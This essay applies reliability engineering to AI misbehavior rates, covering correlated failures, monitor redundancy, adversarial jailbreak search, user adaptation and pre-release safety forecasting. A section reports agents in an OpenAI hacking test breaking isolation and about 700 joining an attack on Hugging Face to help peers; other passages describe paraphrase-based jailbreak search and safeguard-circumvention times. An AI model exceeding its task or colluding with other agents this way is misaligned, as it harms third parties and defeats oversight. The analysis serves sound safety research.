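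Developers could test whether misbehavior grows in proportion to task length by giving an agent shorter and longer versions of the same work. At 10^-5 incidents per human-hour, they would need to run a million one-hour tasks to expect ten incidents, and 250,000 four-hour tasks to expect ten more. For misbehavior that rare, it is safer to report a rate per task, along with the kind and length of task, because that rate requires no assumption about how risk builds up during the task.

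## Why copies and retries of one model do not fail independently

A failure rate gives the expected number of failures, but not how likely they are to happen together. This matters for backups. A chemical plant fits two shutdown valves so that one can close if the other sticks. An operator may run a model twice on the same message, hoping one run catches what the other missed. The benefit of either backup depends on whether the failures are independent.

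### What a second channel adds

Suppose each of two valves fails to close on one demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6 of demands, or one in a million, a thousand times less often than a single valve fails.

Common-cause failures, such as dirt in the pipe that blocks both valves, make the real benefit smaller. Engineers often allow for them by assuming that a fraction β of each valve's failures has a shared cause. With p as the failure probability of one valve, the probability that both fail is

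P_both = βp + [(1 − β)p]^2.

For p = 10^-3 and β = 5%, the probability that both valves fail is 5.1 × 10^-5, so the second valve makes failure only about 20 times rarer. If shared causes disable every valve, a third valve barely reduces the probability of failure further.

β can be small in hardware because parts wear out separately. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* credits this independence for the success of redundant hardware and warns that the same conclusion doesn't automatically hold for software. Two copies of a program contain the same design faults, and if they also receive the same input, β for those faults is 100%.

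### Running the same request again

Suppose an operator uses a language model to screen messages for fraud, runs it twice on each message, and blocks the message if either run flags it. A fraudulent message gets through only if both runs miss it. The three hypothetical models below each miss one fraudulent message in 1,000 on a single run.

| Model | Which messages it misses | Missed by one run | Missed by both of two runs | Missed by all of ten runs |
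|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | Any message, with probability 0.001 | 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 10^-30 |
| Mixed | One message in 100, with probability 0.1 | 10^-3 | 10^-4 | 10^-12 |
| Consistent | One message in 1,000, always | 10^-3 | 10^-3 | 10^-3 |

A test that runs each message only once can't distinguish the erratic model from the consistent one. A second run gives as much protection as a second independent valve if the model is erratic, but if the model is consistent, it doubles the computation and adds no protection.

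With p(x) again as the failure probability on input x, and P as its average over the input distribution, the probability that two runs both fail is

P_both = average of p(x)^2 = P^2 + variance of p(x).

The random draws in two runs on the same message are independent, but a miss on the first run is evidence that the message is difficult, which makes a second miss more likely. The variance term measures this effect. It is zero only if all messages are equally difficult, and in real models p(x) varies enormously between messages. At temperature 0, every model is of the consistent type.

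An operator can find out which type a model is by running it again on the messages it missed. The erratic model would miss 0.1% of them again, the mixed model 10% and the consistent model all of them.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives a fixed model the same task many times and splits its error into bias, which repeats, and variance, which changes from run to run. The paper's main measure is variance's share of the total error. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out the odd result that a model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine scores about 1, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

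These scores make sense if you take a majority vote over many runs, because the vote would correct the mostly correct model's errors and make the mostly wrong model's errors permanent. But a model that errs once in nine million answers would also score about 1. The measure describes what kind of errors a model makes, so it can't replace a failure rate.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) calculates how much information a second run adds. If the results of two runs have a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as 2/(1 + ρ) independent runs. For direct answers from the open model Gemma 4 26B, ρ was 0.87, so two runs counted as 1.07. With other ways of asking, and with another open model, Qwen3-8B, two runs counted as between 1.00 and 1.07, so the second run added almost no information in any case. Each value comes from only about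 40 repeated pairs, and the tasks were judgments rather than safety tests.

Changing the wording may make a retry more useful. *Latent Coherence* (2026) asks models for probabilities that should be consistent with one another, and puts some of the questions in three wordings. For those questions, it treats each inconsistency as a persistent error, which is the same in every wording, plus noise, which changes with the wording. A reworded retry can remove only the noise. The noise could still account for a large share of failures, since paraphrasing a harmful request can change p(x) by several orders of magnitude.

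### A million copies and one possible flaw

Suppose a developer runs a million copies of a model for a day. If each copy has an independent 10^-6 chance of failing, the expected number of failures is one. There is a 37% chance of no failure, a 37% chance of exactly one, and less than a 0.1% chance of more than five. Now suppose instead that a shared flaw has a 10^-6 chance of making every copy fail that day. The expected number is still one, but the actual number is either zero or a million.

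Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, point out that we don't know which inputs a program will receive or which faults it contains. Uncertainty about inputs can be expressed as a frequency, because the developer can count failures over many requests. Uncertainty about faults concerns a single design, which either has the flaw or doesn't, so the 10^-6 chance of a shared flaw is a degree of confidence. Counting failures across the million copies can't confirm it, because they all have the same design.

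A calculation can hide this difference. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that a model never fails, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that one request in 10,000 triggers. The probability of failure on the next request is 0.01 × 10^-4 = 10^-6. At ten million requests a day, the expected number of failures is ten a day, but the actual number will be either zero or about 1,000. If 10^-6 were instead the frequency of failure, there would be about ten failures a day for as long as the model stayed in use. If the first day passes without a failure, the developer can practically rule out the flaw, provided that the day's traffic was typical.

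If each failure costs a $100 refund, the expected cost is the same in both versions of the million-copy example. But many decisions depend on more than the expected cost. A response team that can handle ten incidents a day is almost always sufficient for independent failures but can't handle a million at once. A staged release, in which 1% of copies get the new model first, can limit a shared flaw to 10,000 failures if the flaw appears quickly, but it doesn't make independent failures rarer. Testing a single copy will reveal a shared flaw if the tester finds the conditions that trigger it, and repeating the test on other copies adds nothing.

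Real copies of a language model fall between these extremes. They have identical weights but receive different inputs, so failures from a shared flaw are usually spread out over time. These failures cluster when many copies encounter the same trigger at once, such as a date, a news event or the failure of a shared tool.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared faults through N-version programming. N teams work separately from one specification, all N versions run side by side, and the majority determines the output. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and published the results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

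At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

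Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

The published counts can also be compared with the two valves. The average program failed on 702 inputs, and the average pair failed together on 13. Adding a second program therefore made failure 54 times rarer, compared with about 1,900 times if the programs had failed independently.

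The students had made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. One of their programs failed on 231 inputs as a result, and another failed on 37 of the same 231. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when precision is limited. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

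They anticipated the objection that students are not professionals, noting that the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults. They also admitted that the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and that the result might not extend to other problems.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the paper anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Part of the dispute was about what the result implied. According to Daniels and Tudor, Knight and Leveson maintained in 1990 that the very high reliability claimed for N-version programming was still an unproven hypothesis. Hatton used their data in 1997 to argue for the method. He calculated that a majority vote among three versions had reduced failures by a factor of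 five to nine on average. Independent versions would have achieved a much larger reduction, but he considered this one still worth having when failures are expensive.

Both conclusions fit the data, since a method can be useful and still provide far less benefit than calculated. The European aviation regulator promotes dissimilar software to protect against a shared error that disables all flight controls, while the FAA takes a different view. Daniels and Tudor add that separate teams don't protect against a mistake in the requirements, because every team works from the same ones.

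### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Two programmers who work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)^2. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P_both = average of θ(x)^2 = (average of θ)^2 + variance of θ.

This formula is the same as the one for two runs of one model, except that different programmers replace different random draws. The versions fail independently on any given input. Across all inputs, however, they fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even if the programmers work separately, because some inputs are harder than others.

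A simple example reproduces Knight and Leveson's averages. Suppose 3.8% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on hard inputs 1.85% of the time and never on other inputs. A single version then fails on 703 inputs in a million, and both versions in a pair fail on 13. The example doesn't explain how eight programs could fail on the same input. That would require a few inputs much harder than the rest.

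Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, trace such hard inputs partly to the specification, which may be ambiguous in places, and partly to programmers' shared training and reference books. They also describe how Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to different development methods. If θ_A and θ_B describe two methods, the probability that a version from each fails is

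P_both = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance can be negative. If one method fails only on long inputs and the other only on short ones, they never fail together, which is better than independence. So diversity helps most when the methods tend to fail on different inputs, and using different people or companies doesn't guarantee that.

### Shared errors between language models

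Developers train language models on overlapping collections of text, so different models are likely to fail on many of the same inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger comparison of 349 models, with up to ten options per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if the models came from different companies.

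Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, since a tempting wrong option would also attract many people. The 60% also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both fail, which is what matters for a backup. Kim and colleagues did find a consequence for safety tests that use one model to judge another. The judge tended to overrate less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself.

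In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Part of the shortfall probably comes from weak models outvoting strong ones, but a vote also can't correct an error that most voters share.

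*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, errors also correlate when an event surprises everyone. For example, two excellent forecasters who both give a 70% chance will miss by the same amount whatever happens.

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these programs never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common fault was again geometric. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points instead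 of the smallest circle that contains them, and this fault appeared in all three languages.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. On average, 88% of the programs that had passed a basic check were fully correct. A majority vote among five programs raised this to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independence would have brought. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Programs also shared more failures on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary inputs, which suggests that diversity offers less protection against rare events.

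These studies measure errors in knowledge, forecasting and programming, not how often two models misbehave on the same request. Companies set their own rules for refusals, which could make misbehavior less correlated across models than factual errors are. But if companies train on similar examples of harmful requests, their models may fail to recognize the same unusual ones.

### Agents that influence one another

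The failures described so far had a common cause but did not affect one another. One failure can also cause others. When a power line trips, its load shifts to neighboring lines, which may then trip too. AI agents that can exchange messages may spread misbehavior in a similar way.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined, though some perhaps only briefly. In their written reasoning, agents recognized that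 the attack was outside their task, but gave helping their peers as a reason to take part.

The agents also had common causes of failure. About 95% of those involved were copies of one internal research model, and many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. But these causes don't explain the timing, because hundreds of agents dropped other work to join after one had posted a successful first step and another had reproduced it.

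Dividing 700 by the tens of thousands of agents gives an average failure rate of a few percent at most, but almost no agent's own risk was close to that average. Agents that never found the others could not join the attack, while those already in contact with them were very likely to take part. For estimating how often such attacks occur, this was closer to one event than to 700. The counts are approximate because METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and those agents sometimes made errors.

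A simple model shows how much contact can matter. Suppose each agent that misbehaves draws in R others on average, and each of these again draws in R. One spontaneous failure then leads to

1 + R + R^2 + ... = 1/(1 − R)

failures in total, if R is below 1. With R = 0.5 the total is two, and with R = 0.9 it is ten. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the misbehavior can spread until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it. A developer who tests agents one at a time measures only the spontaneous failures and learns nothing about R.

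Using a mix of models may not help much here, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separating the agents, or monitoring what they send one another, deals with the spread directly.

### Diversity with measured dependence

Diversity can still help, though how much depends on the particular combination. Knight and Leveson wrote that N-version programming might reach a required reliability with more versions, if engineers calculated the benefit with a model that includes shared failures.

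An average can overstate the gain from voting. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three from their 48 programs, and voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one bad program, which any two good ones outvote. Without that program, voting reduces the average only from 173 to about 136. The published counts are consistent with 18 programs failing on the same 419 inputs, so that every group containing two of them fails there too. Voting therefore protected well against one team's mistake but did little when several teams shared a misunderstanding.

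Operators can measure dependence between monitors before they rely on a combination. Suppose one monitor misses 100 of 100,000 harmful test messages, and a monitor from another developer misses ten of those 100. Together they miss about one message in 10,000, so adding the second monitor reduces misses by a factor of ten. If the second monitor misses one message in 1,000 on its own, adding it would have reduced misses by a factor of 1,000 had the failures been independent. The operator could then try other pairings, since some models' failures overlap much less than others'. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, overlap in failures between different models was three times as high for the most similar pair as for the least similar one, on a scale where zero means independence.

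Such measurements can't confirm extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. If two monitors each miss one message in 100,000, independence implies that both miss the same message one time in ten billion. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate directly would take 30 billion messages without a joint miss. The operator can claim the factor of ten from the test, but only for messages like those tested.

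The best check on a language model may be a different kind of system. Suppose a model can authorize payments, and separate software rejects any payment above $1,000. The software can have bugs, but it applies the same limit however an email is worded. Sizewell B's hard-wired backup has the same advantage, because a fault in the primary system's software can't affect it. A fixed limit works only for harms that a simple rule can describe, such as large payments or deleted files, and it would not detect a misleading report.

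## Users who search for failures and users who adapt

Hardware failure rates depend on the assumption that heat, vibration and power surges strike equipment as often as they would if it had no weak points. A cold night, for example, is no more likely because a seal is brittle. The FAA keeps this assumption intact by excluding sabotage from its definition of external events. The provider of a public AI model can't make the same exclusion, because anyone with an account can spend an evening trying to make the model misbehave.

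### How a failing input becomes common

The argument against a plain failure rate has four steps.

1. A failure rate assumes that the conditions that cause failure arrive without regard to the system's weaknesses.
2. Some users look for inputs on which a model misbehaves, whether out of malice, for research or from curiosity.
3. Whoever finds such an input can use it again, because the weights stay the same between requests, and can pass it on, because every copy has those weights.
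4. How often an input arrives therefore depends partly on whether the model fails on it.

The overall probability of misbehavior, P, has a value on any given day, but it can shift as users change their inputs in response to failures. A developer who combines failure probabilities measured in the laboratory with input frequencies from last month's logs therefore can't expect the resulting estimate of P to stay accurate.

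Suppose a model always fails on one particular input, which makes up one in a billion requests in ordinary traffic. At ten million requests a day, the provider expects one failure every 100 days. A developer who runs three million random tests has a 99.7% chance of never seeing the failure. If a user then finds the input and posts it on a forum, and 1,000 readers each send it ten times a day, the model fails 10,000 times a day and P rises from 10^-9 to 10^-3.

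The frequency-ratio bound still holds, but r is about a million, and nobody could have known that before the forum post. With r that large, the developer would need three billion failure-free tests to support even a bound of 10^-3.

### Repetition and search

A user who wants a forbidden answer can simply send the same request again and again. If each try fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is

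1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 10^-6, a thousand tries give about a 0.1% chance of at least one failure. Here p must be the failure probability of the repeated request, p(x), not the average P over all traffic.

A user who learns from each reply is much more likely to find a failure than one who doesn't. A random first guess has a 10^-9 chance of opening a lock with a nine-digit code, whether or not the lock gives feedback. Without feedback, 90 guesses succeed with a probability of about 9 × 10^-8. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, the user needs at most ten guesses per digit and is certain to open it within 90.

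For a search, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) ... (1 − p_n),

where p_k is the chance of success on try k, given everything the user learned from the earlier replies. Blind repetition is the special case in which every p_k equals p_1. If the replies help at all, the later values are higher, and a calculation that uses p_1 throughout understates the risk. With the clicking lock, it does so by a factor of about ten million.

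A model's replies are usually less informative than a click, and nobody knows how fast p_k rises for a typical attacker. But searching can help an attacker a lot. For one request that Angell and colleagues paraphrased, an attacker would have to repeat the original wording about five million times to have an even chance of getting a harmful answer, but would have to repeat the most harmful paraphrase only two or three times.

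The weighted average P is an average-case claim. A worst-case claim would limit the highest p(x) over every input a user could send. Since no average can exceed the maximum, such a limit would hold for any traffic, hostile or not. It can't be established for current language models, because government testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. A useful claim has to fall between the average and the worst case, since the average gives too little information about hostile users and the worst case shows only that they can succeed.

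### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts had a similar argument about terrorism. In 2005 the US Department of Homeland Security chose probabilistic risk analysis, a method with roots in the study of reactor accidents, as the basis for its assessment of bioterrorism. A common version of the method calculates

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences.

Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that such formulas can misdirect spending on protection. The same year, a National Research Council committee objected that terrorists observe defenses and choose their targets accordingly.

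Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended applying the method to terrorism. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether they concern terrorism, earthquakes or machines. Analysts can estimate the probability of an attack under present defenses and update the estimate when the defenses change.

They also argued that refusing to give numbers causes problems. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, had meant a 65% chance, but the State Department took the phrase to mean much less. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

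Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that an attacker may read the defender's estimate of which attacks are likely. If he then avoids the attacks ranked most likely, the ranking becomes wrong. If he is unsure what will work and picks the attack that the defender rates most likely to succeed, the ranking turns out right only because he followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate. Similarly, a developer who publishes failure rates for each kind of harmful request could show attackers which kind is most likely to work.

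Secrecy would not solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In Brown and Cox's example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either one to 200,000.

An attacker who can't learn anything more will choose B. Protecting B heavily then leaves 60,000 expected deaths, and protecting both leaves 120,000. If he can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't, his chance of success rises from 0.60 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. Protecting B heavily then leaves 180,000 expected deaths and protecting both leaves 144,000. Protecting both is now the better choice, although the defender has the same information as before.

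Another of their invented examples is a warning about attack logs:

| Attackers | Plan A: successes / attempts | Plan B: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 10 / 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 / 100 (5%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 / 1,100 (46%) | 110 / 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for each group. It looks safer in the bottom row's totals only because elite attackers rarely used it. A defender who sees only those totals would strengthen the defense against A, and blocking A would push elite attackers towards B. An AI provider faces the same problem if its logs record how often each kind of attempt succeeds but not who made it.

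Ezell replied that the critics had merely "repackaged" limitations already identified in his own paper. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that he had refuted none of their examples. The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Ezell and colleagues accepted that new defenses make old estimates obsolete, and admitted that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a defense. Brown and Cox claimed only that analysts have to model an attacker's research, not that doing so is impossible.

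Ezell and colleagues are right that one can assign a probability to an intelligent opponent's choice. But relying on that probability can change it, whereas a failure rate on a data sheet is supposed to remain valid while people rely on it. Brown and Cox therefore recommend choosing defenses that do reasonably well whatever the attacker might know. In Cox's earlier alternative, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense before picking one.

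Reassessment is more practical for AI providers than it was for Homeland Security. Large terrorist attacks are rare, so analysts mostly had to rely on expert judgment. A provider with millions of users can see many attempts a day and revise its estimates within days, though only for attempts it recognizes.

### Claims per unit of attacker effort

Statisticians can estimate risks even when intelligent opponents cause them. Insurers, for example, sell burglary cover although burglars choose which houses to rob. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) estimates the probability of attacks on the scale of 11 September 2001, with techniques related to those used for earthquakes and floods. These broad, long-term estimates can be useful to an insurer or a government, but they can't show whether a particular building will be attacked. They also depend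 on attackers and defenses changing slowly, and AI models have so far changed much faster than buildings.

For a single system, it is better to measure the effort needed to make it fail. Safe makers have long done this. A TL-30 rating means that a safe withstood 30 minutes of work by testers with common tools, and it does not depend on how many burglars there are. The equivalent for an AI model would be the number of failures per hour of expert work instead of per request.

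Suppose 100 experts each spend 30 hours on a model and none of them makes it misbehave in the specified way. By the 3/n rule, their rate of success is below 3/3,000 = 10^-3 per expert-hour at 95% confidence. An equally skilled attacker who works for 40 hours would have at most a 4% chance of success. If 1,000 such attackers tried, up to about 40 would succeed, so a provider also needs to estimate the number of attackers.

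This calculation adds up hours across experts just as a hardware trial adds up hours across sensors. That works when each attempt is independent of the others, but an expert searching for a failure uses the first 29 hours of work to guide the thirtieth. The 3,000 hours therefore provide no evidence about what one determined person might find in their 200th hour. A test report should give the longest time any one expert spent searching as well as the total.

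The AI Security Institute has reported how long experts needed to get round the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. One took 10 minutes and the other more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. It also warns that a model's compliance does not show that its answer was accurate or that a novice could have obtained it.

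The factor of 40 is imprecise because it comes from only two measurements. If each time reflects a single success, and an expert is equally likely to succeed in every hour, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The second system was probably harder to attack, but how much harder is very uncertain. Effort also varied widely with the provider and the kind of harmful request, so a figure for biological misuse is a poor guide to fraud, even for the same model.

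The ten-minute success relied on a weakness that someone else had already found and made public. A claim stated per expert-hour describes the search for a new weakness, and it no longer applies once somebody publishes one. After that, the harm depends on how many people use the weakness and how quickly the provider responds. In the forum example, fixing it after one day would limit the damage to 10,000 failures, while fixing it after a month would allow 300,000. If anyone can download the weights, the provider can't fix the copies already downloaded.

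### Ordinary users who adapt

Most users aren't trying to break a model, but they also adapt to what it does. They may rephrase a request after a refusal, check its output less after a run of good results, or give it harder tasks. All of these changes can affect the failure rate in service.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how users reacted to refusals in two large public collections of conversations. Looking only at risky first requests, Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a model refused with how often they did so after the same model answered a nearly identical request. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and data set with enough data, a refusal clearly made another message less likely, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear difference.

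In one of those six, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals instead seemed to make another message 8 points more likely, though the interval ran from 6 points less likely to 22 points more likely. Kireyev attributes this estimate to a group of persistent users who retried refused requests. He concludes that the effect depends on the users, so each operator has to measure it in its own logs. The comparison could still be misleading if refused and answered prompts differed in a way his matching missed.

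Retries can raise P substantially. Suppose forbidden requests make up 1% of an assistant's messages, and the model wrongly answers one in 1,000 of them. If refused users give up, these requests add 10^-5 to P. If each user sends three more versions on average, forbidden requests grow to 3.9% of all messages and add 3.9 × 10^-5, even if the model is no more likely to answer a rephrased request. A test set built from first messages would miss this increase.

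Users have some reason to keep trying. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a series of 18 prepared replies to factual questions. They were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. Wrong answers fell in between, even though people recognized that they were less accurate. An explanation made occasional refusals more acceptable but did not help when refusals were frequent. These refusals expressed ignorance, so people may react differently to refusals on safety grounds. The experiment also measured satisfaction rather than what people did next.

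Nahar and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a history of success made users more tolerant of later errors. Users of coding agents also seem to trust them more with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder reports that Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

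Some of this difference may come from selection, because people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. But a change of habit alone would also affect how many failures cause harm. Suppose an agent attempts one destructive action per 10,000 sessions, and users stop 90% of these actions when they approve each one and none when approval is automatic. If 20% of sessions use automatic approval, 0.28 destructive actions per 10,000 sessions get through. If 40% do, the figure rises by 64% to 0.46, although the agent's own failure rate hasn't changed.

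Users also appear to be handing over harder work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%.

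A model made those estimates, and they are coarse. The study also compares all sessions in different months rather than following the same people, so new users and better models may explain part of the change. Still, the shifts are small compared with what an attacker can cause. After the forum post in the earlier example, supporting the old bound on P would take a million times as many failure-free tests. If these classes captured everything relevant and none grew by more than writing and data analysis did, r would be about 2, and twice as many tests would be enough.

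Comparing each class's share also does not show changes within the class. The average value of an operating task rose by about 34% over the same seven months, and more valuable tasks may involve more passwords and irreversible commands.

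## Changes in use, in the model, and between test and deployment

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. The fault was in software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident step by step.

Two navigation units with identical hardware and software measured Ariane 5's movements. One sent its data to the main computer, and the other was the backup. Part of their software aligned the sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds, because on Ariane 4 this had let engineers resume a countdown after a brief interruption. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

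The alignment software converted a value that depended on horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause an error in such a conversion and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they thought it would stay within the limit. But Ariane 5 followed a different path from Ariane 4 and gained horizontal speed much faster. The value became too large, the conversion failed, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later for the same reason. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

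The units shut down after any error because the Ariane programme had planned only for random hardware failures. If a chip burns out, it makes sense to switch off the broken unit and rely on the healthy one. On this flight, both units shut down under that rule even though their hardware was working.

Ariane 4 had never reached such speeds so early in flight, so its record provided no evidence about them. The ratio in the frequency-ratio bound was therefore infinite. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault, but the project partners had agreed to leave the new flight path out of the units' specification. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

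### What has to stay the same

Stationarity, the assumption that conditions stay stable, has two parts for an AI model. Because P = Σ q(x) p(x), a measured P remains valid if neither the input frequencies q(x) nor the failure probabilities p(x) change. Changes in the two could also cancel out, but nobody can rely on that.

The inputs may change, as they did for Ariane 5. A news event or a new tool can bring more requests of a kind that used to be rare, and users may also change what they ask in response to the model's behavior.

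The model may change too. Developers replace the weights with a newer version, and operators edit the system prompt or adjust a filter. The same user message then has a different p(x), and every copy changes at once. Hardware wear is usually gradual and makes failures more likely, while an edited system prompt can suddenly raise or lower P.

Finally, a model may behave differently in tests than with real users, even if its weights and its traffic stay the same. Technically, this is also a difference in inputs, since a model with fixed weights can only respond differently if something in the input differs. But the difference comes from the test itself, so more tests of the same kind don't reveal it.

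### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before releasing a new model, a developer has plenty of traffic, but all of it is from the old model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether old traffic can predict how often a new model will misbehave in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026.

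Their method cuts off a real conversation with the old model after a randomly chosen user message and has the new model write the next reply. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the reply for 20 categories of behavior. Eleven concern unacceptable content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. The forecast is the share of replies the grader flags. After the release, the team graded real replies from the new model in the same way and compared the two rates.

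The data exclude OpenAI's business customers, programmers who call the model directly, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Both rates come from the same grader, so agreement between them shows that the forecast predicts the grader's results. Misbehavior that the grader fails to detect would be missing from both.

Across 60 combinations of category and new model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecaster who knew only which behaviors are common and which are rare would also get a high correlation, because the rates vary so widely. GPT-5.4's ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

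Predicting changes in rates is harder. When a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one deployment to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, use an older test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. On the 13 large changes for which both methods gave a prediction, the simulation was correct on 12 and the older test on seven.

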